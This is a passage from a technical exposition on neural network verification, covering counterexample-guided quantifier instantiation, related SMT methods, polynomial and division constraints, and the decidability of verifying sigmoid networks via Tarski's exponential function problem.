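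The two points in the surjectivity run are the same formulas that an earlier section used to show that the small network is surjective. This is expected because the method also constructs functions. *On Counterexample Guided Quantifier Instantiation for Synthesis in CVC4* (Reynolds, Deters and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for that purpose. If a finite set of instances refutes "some y has no matching x", we can compute a matching x from the terms in those instances. Here the function returns the second point if the network outputs y there, and the first point otherwise.

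### Instantiating with numbers instead

A simpler loop would substitute the counterexample's own coordinates into φ. With (1.3, 0.7), the instance is "if (1.3, 0.7) is in the ball, then −0.2 > 0". The conclusion is false, so the point must lie outside the ball, which means ε < 0.3. Each such instance requires only that ε be less than the distance from (1, 1) to one point.

For r = 1/4 the run can look like this:

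| Round | Candidate ε | Counterexample | Score | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | (1.3, 0.7) | −0.2 | ε < 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.275 | (1.275, 0.725) | −0.1 | ε < 0.275 |
| 3 | 0.2625 | (1.2625, 0.7375) | −0.05 | ε < 0.2625 |

Each round halves the distance to 1/4, so the loop never ends. The correct answer is no, but proving it requires the instance ε < 1/4, which only the point (1.25, 0.75) provides because every other counterexample is farther from (1, 1). A solver that tends to return corner points might propose ε = 1/4 immediately and finish, but that possibility does not guarantee termination.

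If a network's inputs are pixels with whole values from 0 to 255, the loop must end because it can add each image at most once. It also ends if the outer variables have finitely many values, because every instance rules out at least the current candidate. In Wurm's trigger problem, for example, the patch values come from a finite list. The resulting bound on the number of iterations is of little practical use, since a patch of nine pixels with 256 values each has about 5 × 10^21 candidates.

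The loop in the 2015 synthesis paper accepts any term whose value equals that of the counterexample, so either 1.3 or 1 + ε would work. The paper's sequel on linear arithmetic adds a rule that uses bounds to choose the term, which guarantees termination.

Solvers can also replace numbers with terms in other ways. According to Niemetz, Preiner and colleagues (2018), Z3 generalizes a concrete counterexample by picking terms that equal its values in the current model. For example, when ε = 0.3, Z3 could replace 1.3 with 1 + ε if that term were available.

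### Why the loop ends

The termination proof relies on step 4 having only finitely many terms to choose from and on the loop never choosing the same combination twice.

The first fact holds because every term comes from a comparison in φ. For the small network, we can write φ with one case for each on/off pattern and no variables for neurons. Solving its comparisons for x1 gives seven possible bounds:

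1 − ε,  1 + ε,  −x2,  x2,  1 − x2,  3·x2 − 1,  x2 − 1/2

The term for x1 comes from solving one of the comparisons in φ for x1, possibly with δ added or subtracted. Substituting it into φ leaves a formula with finitely many comparisons, which in turn give finitely many terms for x2. The same argument works for any number of variables, but φ must be linear so that solving a comparison for one variable gives a linear term in the others.

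For the second fact, Reynolds and colleagues show that the chosen point is a counterexample for the current candidate. If we replace the value of x1 with its least upper bound, the value can only rise, so the lower bounds still hold. The upper bounds hold too, because we chose the least of them, and comparisons without x1 do not change. If the bound is strict, the original value lies below it, and δ is small enough to fit in the gap. The same reasoning covers the greatest lower bound, and repeating it for each variable turns the counterexample into the chosen point.

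The new instance is therefore false for the current candidate. The candidate satisfies all the earlier instances, so the new combination of terms differs from every earlier one. Each round uses up one combination from a finite set and consists of two searches that a complete solver for quantifier-free LRA always finishes. The procedure is therefore complete for "there exists, for all" questions in LRA. We can also decide "for all, there exists" questions by negating them, as we did for surjectivity.

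The loop is closely related to quantifier elimination. Reynolds and colleagues explain that it generates the same pieces as a classical elimination method, but one at a time and only when a counterexample requires them, rather than all at once. The seven bounds for x1 can be combined with terms for x2 in dozens of ways, and the first run above needed one of those combinations.

### Larger networks

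300 ReLUs have too many on/off patterns to write out a case for each, so φ has to keep its variables for neurons. The inner "for all" covers these variables as well as the inputs, so there is still only one quantifier alternation. The loop then chooses terms for the neurons as well. In the first run, it replaces h1 with 2, h2 with 2ε and s with 1 − 4ε.

These terms assume that both ReLUs are on. The instance is now the implication "if these values fit the network, the score is positive", so it constrains only the candidates for which the same on/off pattern holds at the chosen point. In the example, these candidates include every positive ε. In a larger network, the pattern may change as the outer variables change, and the loop may need another instance for the same region of inputs. Each instance also adds a set of constraints about as large as the network, so the searches in steps 2 and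 3 become harder with every round.

The finite set of terms gives no useful limit on the number of rounds. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, polynomially many robustness-type queries cannot decide Wurm's trigger problem, so on some networks the loop needs very many rounds or very large instances.

### Whole numbers

Reynolds and colleagues prove the same result for linear integer arithmetic, where division makes the problem harder. From 3x ≥ a, we cannot conclude that x = a/3 is a possible value, because a may not be divisible by 3. The loop therefore uses the counterexample to find a small correction and adds it to the bound so that the division leaves no remainder.

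One of their examples shows the effect with the claim that some whole number a is not of the form 3x + y, where x is a whole number and y is 0, 1 or 2. The first counterexample has y = 0, and the resulting instance rules out all multiples of 3. The next candidate leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, and the instance rules out all numbers with that remainder. The third instance does the same for remainder 2, and the loop reports that the claim is false.

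The corrections are always smaller than a number computed from the formula's coefficients, so the set of terms is still finite and the termination proof still applies. However, the set grows as the coefficients get larger, and they can be large for networks because a weight such as 0.7431 becomes 7431 when we multiply a comparison by 10,000 to clear the decimals.

A question about whole-number pixel values and a real-valued radius mixes integer and real variables. In the journal version, *Solving Quantified Linear Arithmetic by Counterexample-Guided Instantiation* (2017), Reynolds and colleagues combine their two procedures for such formulas but leave completeness to future work. These formulas were already known to be decidable, since the automata from Bollig's proof handle both kinds of variable. Schoisswohl, Kovacs and Korovin have since published Viras, a quantifier elimination procedure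 that decides mixed formulas.

### More than one alternation

The 2015 proof covers only one quantifier alternation, but a lemma in the journal version suggests a way to handle more than one. The lemma shows that when the loop ends, its instances together are equivalent to the original "for all" statement. In the first run, "every point in the ball has a positive score" is equivalent to 1 − 4ε > 0, which is also the result of quantifier elimination.

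To decide a question of the form "for all a there exists b such that for all x, φ", we first run the loop on the innermost part, treating both a and b as outer variables. The instances it generates replace "for all x, φ" with a formula that contains only a and b. This leaves a question of the form "for all a there exists b", whose negation again has one alternation. Each additional alternation requires another run of the loop, on a formula that the previous run may have made considerably larger.

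Solvers try to avoid finishing the inner loop before starting the outer one. The 2015 paper sketches a method that gives each inner quantified formula a true/false label and instantiates all the formulas during one search, but leaves the full treatment to later work. The journal version presents a strategy that handles any number of quantifier alternations without requiring the user to move all quantifiers to the front first.

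### Three methods that resemble it

Several other methods in verification alternate between guesses and checks, or add instances of quantified formulas, and their names are easy to confuse.

SMT solvers traditionally handle "for all" with E-matching. The solver takes a pattern from the quantified formula, such as f(x), and looks for terms that match it, such as f(3), among the facts it already has, taking known equalities into account. Each match gives it a value for x. *From Counter-Model-based Quantifier Instantiation to Quantifier Elimination in SMT* (Reynolds and Tinelli, 2019) describes E-matching as the most widely used technique for refuting quantified problems in SMT, with applications in software verification tools such as Dafny.

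E-matching also builds up a list of instances, as in the loop above, but the solver chooses them by their form rather than by what a counterexample requires. The method is incomplete. For example, "for all real x, x ≤ a" is false for every a, and an instance such as a + 1 ≤ a refutes it. E-matching misses this instance because the formula has no function symbol to match and does not contain a + 1. The terms in the surjectivity run, such as (y + 1)/4, do not occur in the original question either. E-matching can also produce too many instances. Reynolds and Tinelli describe runs in which each round adds ten times as many instances as the one before, until the solver times out.

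Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis searches for a program or function that meets a specification. It proposes a candidate that works on a finite set of concrete inputs, checks it on all inputs and, if the check fails, adds the failing input (the counterexample) to the set. The run in which we instantiated with numbers was such a loop, and it shows why the method is not complete in general. The method always terminates if there are finitely many inputs or candidates.

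The boundary between the two methods is blurry. *LOUD* (2024) presents a specification synthesis tool and calls its algorithm counterexample-guided quantifier instantiation, after the work of Reynolds and colleagues. However, the algorithm keeps a finite set of concrete values and adds one whenever a candidate fails, so the termination proof for terms chosen from bounds does not apply.

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement first merges neurons to obtain a smaller network whose output is never below the original's. If the smaller network's output cannot exceed a given limit, neither can the original's. If it can, the solver runs the original network on the input that exceeded the limit. If the original stays within the limit, the counterexample is false, and the solver splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the check.

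Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, illustrate this with a network that has one input x and two hidden neurons:

```
original:  N(x)  = 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x)
merged:    N′(x) = 7·ReLU(10x)
```

The merged neuron has the larger of the two input weights and the sum of the two output weights. For x between 20 and 21, the original network satisfies the claim that N(x) never exceeds 800, because its maximum is N(21) = 714. The merged network N′ violates the claim at x = 20, where N′(20) = 1400, but this is not a counterexample for the original network because N(20) = 680. Splitting the merged neuron restores the original network, so merging and then splitting takes longer than checking the original directly.

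Cohen and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the limit as well. On the given interval, N′ is at least 1400 and N is at most 714, so N′ exceeds N by at least 686. Showing that N′ is at most 800 + 686 = 1486 is therefore enough. Since N′(21) = 1470, the claim can now be proved using the merged network without any refinement.

The abstraction loop terminates because a finite network allows only finitely many splits before the original network is restored. The loop is complete whenever the verifier that checks each network is complete. But it checks universal properties of one fixed network, and cannot be used to choose a patch or a radius. In our small network, it could not merge the two hidden neurons because one raises the score and the other lowers it.

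| Method | What counterexamples refine | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample-guided instantiation | instances of the formula, with terms in the outer variables | yes, for linear real or linear integer arithmetic with one alternation |
| E-matching | nothing; syntactic matches add instances | no |
| Counterexample-guided synthesis | a set of concrete inputs | only in special cases, such as finitely many inputs or candidates |
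| Abstraction refinement of networks | the simplified network | yes, for universal properties, if the underlying verifier is |

### Whether network verifiers use it

No published network verifier appears to use counterexample-guided instantiation. Reynolds and Tinelli list the tools that had implemented a variant by 2019 (Z3, SPACER, Yices, CVC4, UFO and Boolector), and none is a network verifier. The benchmarks in the 2015 arithmetic paper come from areas such as program verification, compiler optimization and synthesis. Wurm's September 2026 overview of complete network verifiers lists their foundations as SMT solving, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound with bound propagation. This evidence is not proof, since a tool may use the method under another name.

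The theorem of Reynolds and colleagues applies to every LRA question with one quantifier alternation, so it covers piecewise-linear networks only through their LRA encoding. A general solver such as CVC4 could therefore decide in principle whether a network has a trigger patch, but the theorem does not make this practical. General SMT solvers performed poorly on the single search in Katz and colleagues' work, and this problem would require many searches, each over a growing number of constraints.

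Network verifiers could do part of this work. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query can express the check of a fixed patch, as well as the search for a new patch that works on all the images collected so far, using one copy of the network per image. A loop built this way would instantiate with concrete images, so it would be guaranteed to terminate only if the patches or the images come from a finite set.

Pham and Sun, whose approach to triggers Wurm discusses, combine statistical sampling with abstract interpretation instead of solving the problem exactly. They certify that no trigger of a given shape reaches a given success rate.

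## Products and division

Simplex, Fourier–Motzkin elimination and counterexample-guided instantiation depend on linear comparisons. A formula that multiplies or divides two variables is outside linear real arithmetic (LRA), so the guarantees of these procedures no longer apply. Such formulas are still decidable, because Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every first-order formula built from addition, multiplication and order over the reals, whatever its quantifiers.

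Bollig notes that Tarski's original algorithm has nonelementary running time, which means that no exponential tower of fixed height bounds it. Later work reduced this to doubly exponential time.

### Cylindrical algebraic decomposition

The standard practical method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, divides space into finitely many cells so that each polynomial in the formula keeps the same sign (positive, negative or zero) throughout each cell. The quantifier-free part of the formula then has the same truth value throughout each cell, so testing one sample point per cell is enough.

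Take the small network and a Euclidean ball around (1, 1). Write u = x1 − 1 and v = x2 − 1 for the changes to the inputs, and ρ for ε². Where both ReLUs are on, the score is 1 − u + 3v, and the search for a counterexample is:

∃u ∃v (u² + v² ≤ ρ ∧ 1 − u + 3v ≤ 0)

(The other on/off patterns have counterexamples only at larger distances, so we can leave them out.)

The first phase, projection, removes one variable at a time. To remove u, we ask where the picture along the u-axis changes. The circle's two solutions for u merge when v² = ρ. The line meets the circle when u = 1 + 3v also satisfies u² + v² = ρ. These events give two polynomials without u:

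```
v² − ρ
10v² + 6v + 1 − ρ
```

We remove v in the same way. The roots of the first polynomial merge at ρ = 0, those of the second merge at ρ = 1/10, and the two polynomials share a root at ρ = 1/9. These three values and the four intervals around them are the cells for ρ.

The second phase, lifting, picks a sample from each cell and adds the other variables back. At ρ = 0.05, no sample for v and u satisfies both conditions. At ρ = 1/10, the double root v = −0.3 gives u = 0.1 and hence the counterexample (1.1, 0.7). Every cell above 1/10 also contains a solution. A counterexample therefore exists exactly when ε² ≥ 1/10, matching the threshold of 1/√10 we found earlier from the distance to a line.

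Like Fourier–Motzkin elimination, projection works on pairs, so removing one variable can turn n polynomials into about n², and removing k variables can turn them into about n^(2^k). Their degrees also rise. This makes the method impractical for a formula with a variable for each of 300 ReLUs. Theoretical algorithms need only singly exponential time when all quantifiers are "there exists", but solvers still rely mainly on variants of the decomposition.

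### Where products come from

Euclidean distance puts squares in the property, and polynomial activations put them in the network. Replacing both ReLUs in the small network with squares, for instance, gives

(x1 + x2)² − 2(x1 − x2)² − 1 = −x1² + 6·x1·x2 − x2² − 1

Squares are enough to produce any product, because x·y = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

Attention layers, the central part of a transformer, multiply quantities that all depend on the input. An attention score is the dot product of two vectors computed from different parts of the input, so it is quadratic in the input. The layer then multiplies these scores by other values computed from the input, which makes the result cubic. Standard attention also applies softmax to the scores, which adds exponentials.

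Unknown weights are a fourth source. Suppose that we replace the weight 2 in the small network with w and ask whether some w makes the network robust:

∃w ∀x1 ∀x2 (Ball → h1 − w·h2 − 1 > 0)

The inputs determine h2, so w·h2 multiplies an existential variable by a universal one. For a square ball with radius ε below 1/2, the lowest score that depends on w is 1 − 2εw, reached at the corner (1 + ε, 1 − ε). The network is robust exactly when 2εw < 1. If ε is fixed, this condition is linear in w. If ε is also unknown, the boundary is a hyperbola, which no LRA formula can define. Products of this kind also make verification with uncertain weights ∃R-complete.

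### Why linear term selection fails

The general termination theorem of Reynolds and colleagues does not mention linearity. What fails for products is the rule for choosing the terms.

In LRA, solving a comparison for a variable gives another linear term, such as 1 + ε. In the Euclidean ball, the upper bound on u is √(ρ − v²), which is not a term in the language of addition and multiplication. We can still substitute it and remove the root by squaring. For example, 1 + 3v ≤ √(ρ − v²) holds when ρ − v² ≥ 0 and either 1 + 3v ≤ 0 or (1 + 3v)² ≤ ρ − v². Virtual substitution, an elimination method, works this way for polynomials of low degree. But each substitution can raise the degree of the remaining polynomials, and from degree five on, there is no general formula for the roots that uses only arithmetic and radicals.

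The loop can fall back on the counterexample's own coordinates, but then it may never end, as in the earlier run with numbers.

Solvers therefore use other methods for polynomials. Z3's algebraic procedure assigns values to the variables one at a time. When no value fits the next variable, the procedure uses projection to find a cell around the current values in which the same conflict occurs, and excludes that cell. There are finitely many such cells, and the solver computes only those in which it reaches a conflict.

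Incremental linearization takes less computation. It replaces each product, such as w·h, with a new variable p and solves the resulting linear problem. Suppose the solution has w = 2, h = 3 and p = 5. The solver then adds a linear fact that the solution violates, such as "if w = 2, then p = 2·h", and solves the problem again. This often refutes a formula quickly, but a refutation may need infinitely many such facts. cvc5, the successor of CVC4, combines this method with one based on algebraic decomposition.

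A solver may also return "unknown" when it has only incomplete methods for the formula, or when the formula mixes polynomials with quantifiers, integers or exponentials.

### Division by cases

Dividing by a known nonzero constant is linear. Dividing by a variable expression is sometimes linear too, depending on what the formula compares the quotient with.

Consider the share of the small network's hidden activity that comes from the first neuron, and require it to exceed two thirds:

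h1/(h1 + h2) > 2/3

Neither h1 nor h2 is ever negative, so the denominator is positive unless both are 0. When it is positive, we can multiply by it without reversing the inequality, which gives h1 > 2·h2. This condition is linear, so every LRA procedure applies. In a square ball of radius ε around (1, 1), the denominator is positive for every ε below 1. The lowest value of h1 − 2·h2 is 2 − 4ε, at (1 + ε, 1 − ε), so the share stays above two thirds exactly when ε < 1/2.

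If the denominator can have either sign, the formula needs two cases. For a quotient t/u and a constant c, the condition t/u > c becomes:

```
(u > 0 ∧ t > c·u)  ∨  (u < 0 ∧ t < c·u)
```

This is linear whenever t and u are. The case u = 0 is missing because the quotient has no value there.

Now compare the same share with an input instead of a constant:

h1/(h1 + h2) > x2

Multiplying by the denominator gives h1 > x2·(h1 + h2), which contains a product. Where both ReLUs are on, h1 + h2 = 2·x1, so the condition is x1 + x2 > 2·x1·x2, which is quadratic. Where only the first ReLU is on, the share is 1, so the condition is x2 < 1, which is linear. A solver that splits on the ReLUs first may therefore need polynomial reasoning in only some of the cases.

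We can replace a general quotient t/u with a new variable q and require q·u = t and u ≠ 0. Multiplication can therefore express division over the reals, so Tarski's theorem covers it.

### When the denominator is zero

At the input (−1, 0), both ReLUs output 0, so the share is 0/0. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, division always has a value, but the standard does not specify that value when the denominator is zero. A solver may therefore choose any number for 0/0, as long as it uses the same number each time. Z3 and cvc5 follow this convention.

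The choice can change the result of verification. Take the claim that the share is at most two thirds, at the single input (−1, 0):

| Interpretation | Condition checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator multiplied out | 0 ≤ 0 | the claim holds |
| SMT-LIB division | the solver may set 0/0 to 1 | counterexample |
| Standard floating point | 0/0 is "not a number", and the comparison is false | the claim fails |

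A user who simplifies the formula by hand and a user who gives the quotient to a solver can get opposite answers for the same network. They can avoid this by first checking whether the denominator can be zero anywhere in the ball. Checking h1 + h2 = 0 is a linear query. If the answer is UNSAT, the three interpretations agree over the real numbers, though rounding can still make them differ. Otherwise, the specification has to state what should happen when the denominator is zero.

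### Layer normalization

Transformers usually contain layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values z1, ..., zn using their own mean m and variance V:

```
y_i = g_i·(z_i − m)/√(V + c) + b_i

V = ((z1 − m)² + ... + (zn − m)²)/n
```

Training fixes g_i and b_i, and c is a small positive constant that keeps the denominator above 0. The layer computes m and V from each input, so it isn't affine, unlike batch normalization after training.

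We can remove both the root and the division by adding a variable r for the denominator:

```
r > 0  ∧  r² = V + c  ∧  r·(y_i − b_i) = g_i·(z_i − m)
```

All of these constraints are polynomial. The inputs determine r, so r can share their quantifier, as the variables for neurons do. Robustness therefore remains decidable over the reals for a ReLU network with layer normalization, although the linear procedures no longer decide it.

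If the classifier compares two values that have the same positive g_i and have b_i = 0, the common factor g_i/r cancels, leaving a comparison of the original values. With a nonzero bias, r usually stays in the condition.

In the small network, suppose we normalize h1 and h2 with g_i = 1 and b_i = 0. Where both ReLUs are on, h1 and h2 have mean x1 and deviate from it by x2 and −x2. The first normalized value is x2/√(x2² + c), which exceeds 0.6 exactly when x2 > 0.75·√c, or x2 > 0.0075 for c = 0.0001. This condition is linear only because two values always deviate from their mean by equal and opposite amounts. With three or more values, the corresponding condition is generally quadratic.

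### Polynomial specifications for ReLU networks

The specification for a piecewise-linear network can also be polynomial because of the physical system the network controls. A car closing in on another at speed v and braking at a constant rate B needs a distance of v²/(2B) to avoid a collision. A quadratic inequality therefore determines whether the network may accelerate the car.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from control rules proven to keep a system safe for unlimited time. They derive a condition on the network's inputs and outputs from these rules. If the network satisfies this condition throughout the relevant region, the safety proof also applies to the system the network controls. The condition usually contains polynomials, which most network verifiers cannot handle.

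Their method for checking it, Mosaic, lets a linear verifier do most of the work:

1. Replace the polynomial constraints with piecewise-linear ones that do not exclude any real counterexample.
2. Divide the inputs into regions, so that each region becomes one query for a linear verifier.
3. Enumerate every region that contains a counterexample to the linear version and on which the network is a single affine map.
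4. In each of these regions, replace the network with its affine map and check the original polynomial constraints exactly.

In the small network, a simple linear approximation of the Euclidean ball with ε = 0.3 is the surrounding square, which contains counterexamples in a triangle near (1.3, 0.7). The last step, an exact check, shows that no point in that triangle lies in the ball, so the network is robust.

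Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic is sound and complete for polynomial specifications of piecewise-linear networks when all inputs and outputs have given ranges. The proof needs a complete linear verifier that can enumerate all counterexample regions, and an exact solver for the polynomials.

The exact check has no variables for neurons, which reduces the worst-case cost considerably. With M comparisons in the specification, N ReLUs and I inputs, and with quantities such as the degree held constant, the bounds are:

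```
Mosaic:                        2^(M + N + 2^I)
whole network as polynomials:  2^(M + 2^(N + I))
```

Only the number of inputs remains in the double exponent. This suits controllers, which often have few inputs, but it would not help with a polynomial specification for images.

Teuber and colleagues tested an implementation on networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs. In the tests, the other aircraft flew level, while the vertical speed of the pilot's aircraft, the height difference and the time to a near collision varied widely. Each advisory that the pilot might already have received was a separate case.

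When the previous instruction was "do not climb" or "do not descend", the tool proved the networks safe, in 0.35 and 0.28 hours respectively. In the other six cases it found them unsafe, and listed between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions in 3.7 to 5.5 hours. In one counterexample, the network issues an instruction to descend after an earlier instruction to climb, which leads to a near collision six seconds later.

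The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact check because the linear approximation produced false counterexamples. Dividing up the inputs first also reduced the number of linear queries for this specification. Mosaic produced about 19,000, whereas rewriting the formula into separate linear queries could produce up to 39 trillion.

The two safe results do not cover the advisory "clear of conflict", and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples even after the two advisories with safe results. The networks, at 270 ReLUs, are also far smaller than those local robustness verifiers can handle, though such verifiers check only a tiny part of the input space.

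### Counting critical points of polynomial networks

*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* uses the geometry of the decision boundary to measure how hard robustness is to verify. The largest safe Euclidean radius around an input is the distance to the nearest boundary point, where the line to the input is usually perpendicular to the boundary. Boundary points with this property are called critical points, and the distance to the nearest one is the radius.

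The Euclidean distance degree is the number of critical points for a typical input, including those with complex coordinates. Complex points cannot be counterexamples, but including them makes the count the same for almost every input.

The small network with squares instead of ReLUs has a hyperbola as its boundary, and the degree is 4. From (1, 1), all four critical points happen to be real:

| Critical point | Distance from (1, 1) |
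|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.35) | 0.645 |
| (0.35, 0.98) | 0.645 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.707 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 2.121 |

The network is robust up to a radius of about 0.645. Someone who checked only the diagonal would find (0.5, 0.5) and report a radius that is too large.

For one hidden layer, an activation of degree d and typical weights, the degree is

d·(1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + ... + (d − 1)^(m−1))

where m is the number of inputs or hidden neurons, whichever is smaller. For squares this is just 2m, so even m = 784 gives only 1,568 critical points. For cubes it is 3·(2^m − 1), which already exceeds three million at m = 20.

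Narrow layers reduce the degree in deeper networks. With three inputs, squares as activations and two hidden layers of three neurons each, the degree is 52. It falls to 36 if the second hidden layer has two neurons, and to 12 if it has one. Special weights can lower the degree further. With two inputs and one hidden layer of squares, the degree is 4 if the boundary is a typical ellipse or hyperbola, 3 if it is a parabola and 2 if it is a circle. A penalty during training can encourage boundaries with a lower degree. In one small experiment, the penalty pushed the boundary towards two crossing lines and lowered the degree from 4 to 2.

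The certification method finds the critical points by homotopy continuation. It starts with a polynomial system whose solutions are known, gradually changes it into the system for the critical points, and tracks each solution numerically. It then keeps the real solutions and selects the one nearest to the input. For a typical input, the method must therefore follow at least as many paths as the degree, but the degree does not determine the running time, since a poor starting system adds paths that do not end at a critical point.

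As printed, the algorithm can also miss the nearest boundary point if the boundary has a cusp. Three neurons with cubic activations can compute this score:

x2² − x1³ = ((x2 + 1)³ − (x2 − 1)³ − 2)/6 − x1³

At (−1, 0) the score is 1, and the nearest boundary point is (0, 0), at distance 1. The score's gradient is zero at (0, 0), so that point does not solve the equations for critical points. The equations have no real solutions, so the algorithm would certify every radius, even though the score is negative at (0.5, 0). Typical weights do not produce cusps, but a certificate for a particular network has to rule them out, for example by also solving for boundary points where the gradient is zero.

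The paper's experiments apply the same measure to attention without softmax, whose decision boundary is cubic. For inputs of ten numbers, the highest degree found was 1,155, compared with 3,069 for a typical cubic boundary in ten dimensions. So the structure of attention makes the problem easier than the boundary's cubic degree suggests, at least for these very small inputs.

### Products of whole numbers

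Tarski's theorem depends on the variables being real. Bollig contrasts it with the theory of the natural numbers with addition and multiplication, which is undecidable by Gödel's work. Whole numbers alone do not make a theory of the reals undecidable, as the automata-based proof for LRA showed. Adding both whole numbers and multiplication does, because the theory can then express every statement about natural numbers with addition and multiplication.

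The difference between whole numbers and reals appears even without quantifier alternation. In 1970, Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number root. Networks with square activations can compute any such polynomial, because products can be computed from squares. So no algorithm can decide for every such network whether some whole-number input gives the output 0. The same question is decidable over the reals.

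The undecidability requires an unlimited range of inputs, so it does not affect images whose pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255.

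## Exponentials and inputs of unbounded length

Sigmoid, tanh and softmax all contain the exponential function. No formula built from polynomials can define it, so Tarski's theorem does not cover networks that use these functions. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can always verify them. Researchers have proved that no such algorithm exists for several kinds of networks that accept inputs of any length.

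### Tarski's exponential function problem

Take the small network, replace its two ReLUs with sigmoids and change its bias from −1 to 1/2:

s(x1, x2) = σ(x1 + x2) − 2σ(x1 − x2) + 1/2

At (1, 1) the score is about 0.38. The lowest score in the square of radius ε is at the corner (1 + ε, 1 − ε), as before, and it reaches 0 at ε ≈ 0.401. To write the search for a counterexample as a formula, we give each sigmoid with input z and output y an extra variable E:

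E = exp(z)  ∧  y·(1 + E) = E

Tanh works the same way. The formula now needs addition, multiplication, order and exp over the reals. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether the first-order theory of this structure is decidable, and the question is still open. Isac and colleagues note that adding the sine function and the constants π and log 2 makes the theory undecidable.

Exact ties are a large part of the difficulty. A program can compute an expression with exponentials to any number of digits, which can eventually show that the value is not 0 but can never prove that it is exactly 0.

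Schanuel's conjecture would rule out unexpected algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. The conjecture is that if n complex numbers are linearly independent over the rationals, then among these numbers and their exponentials, at least n are algebraically independent, meaning that no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients relates them. Applied to the numbers 1 and πi, this would imply that no such polynomial relates e and π. Nobody has yet proved even that e + π is irrational.

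In 1996, Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the theory of the reals with exp is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues applied this result to neural networks in *Verisig* (2018). If the conjecture is true, an algorithm can decide every polynomial property of a sigmoid network with rational weights, whatever its depth.

### From networks to exponentials and back

A procedure for the reals with exp would therefore verify sigmoid and tanh networks. Isac and colleagues prove that, conversely, a procedure that could verify every network built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU would solve Tarski's problem. NLReLU is a less common activation, defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

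Their proof first recovers the logarithm. For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is ln(x). For x between 0 and 1, they run sigmoid and tanh backwards, which a formula can do by requiring σ(a) = x and tanh(b) = x:

```
a          =  ln(x) − ln(1 − x)
2b         =  ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)
NLReLU(x)  =  ln(1 + x)

a − 2b + NLReLU(x)  =  ln(x)
```

Swapping the variables in y = ln(x) gives y = exp(x). For positive numbers, x·y = z is equivalent to ln(x) + ln(y) = ln(z), and treating the signs case by case extends this to all reals. So linear comparisons and these activations can express everything in Tarski's problem.

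However, Tarski's problem includes formulas with any pattern of quantifiers, while a verification query has only "there exists". Bollig avoids this mismatch by allowing any quantifiers in the network formulas too, so he can translate every formula piece by piece. Isac and colleagues want to use only verification queries, so they need to turn an arbitrary formula into an existential one. An equivalent existential formula always exists, but they know of no method for finding it.

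They therefore replace exp with the function e(x) = exp(1/(1 + x²)), whose values stay between 1 and 2.72. By results of Macintyre and Wilkie, an algorithm can then find the existential formula, and deciding the resulting theory is enough to decide the theory with exp.

### Sigmoid alone

The theorem does not directly say how hard it is to verify networks with only sigmoids, because the logarithm also needed tanh and NLReLU. Tanh is no obstacle, since tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1. Isac and colleagues leave the removal of NLReLU to future work, but a different encoding does remove it. It begins with reciprocals:

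```
σ(k) = 2/3         so exp(k) = 2
σ(u) = a
σ(u + k) = b       so b = 2a/(1 + a)

1/(1 + a)  =  1 − b/2
```

For example, a = 0.25 gives b = 0.4, and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is 1/1.25. This defines the reciprocal of every number between 1 and 2, and rescaling extends it to any bounded range of positive numbers that stays away from 0. Squares can be defined from reciprocals, because 1/z − 1/(z + 1) is the reciprocal of z² + z, and products can be defined from squares, as in the previous section. The exponential of a bounded number x is 1/σ(−x) − 1.

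This works only for bounded numbers, whereas the variables in Tarski's problem are unbounded. But every real number can be written as a fraction p/q with p between −1 and 1 and q above 0 and at most 1. Multiplying out the denominators turns each equation between fractions into one between bounded products. The function e(x) can also be handled, because its exponent 1/(1 + x²) becomes q²/(p² + q²), which lies between 0 and 1. A complete procedure for sigmoid networks would therefore solve Tarski's problem even without NLReLU.

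The queries in this argument use linear equations relating the network's inputs to its outputs, as the definition of Isac and colleagues allows. An ordinary robustness query constrains inputs and outputs separately, so it could be easier to decide.

### One hidden layer

With a single hidden layer of sigmoids, such queries are decidable whether or not Schanuel's conjecture is true. Ivanov and colleagues prove this by making the exponentials of the inputs the new variables. If X1 = exp(x1) and X2 = exp(x2), the two hidden neurons of the sigmoid network become

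σ(x1 + x2) = X1·X2/(1 + X1·X2)  and  σ(x1 − x2) = X1/(X1 + X2)

The score is now a quotient of polynomials in X1 and X2, which Tarski's theorem covers. Fractional weights only require rescaling the inputs first. The method fails for networks with a second hidden layer, which would take exponentials of these quotients, and for properties that contain both x1 and a neuron's output.

The theorem as stated assumes that the exponentials of the biases and of the rescaled interval endpoints are rational. Ivanov and colleagues call their assumptions mild, but exp(r) is irrational for every nonzero rational r, so this one excludes almost every network and ball anyone would write down. The theorem doesn't need this assumption. If the biases and endpoints are rational, their exponentials are all powers of one number t = exp(1/D), for some whole number D. Quantifier elimination can treat t as a free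 variable and leaves only comparisons between polynomials in t. Since t is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients, computing enough digits settles each comparison. Robustness of the sigmoid network at (1, 1) is therefore decidable for every rational ε.

### When softmax matters

Softmax turns scores s1, ..., sn into probabilities by dividing each exp(si) by the sum of all the exponentials. Formulas about the predicted class can omit softmax, as we saw earlier.

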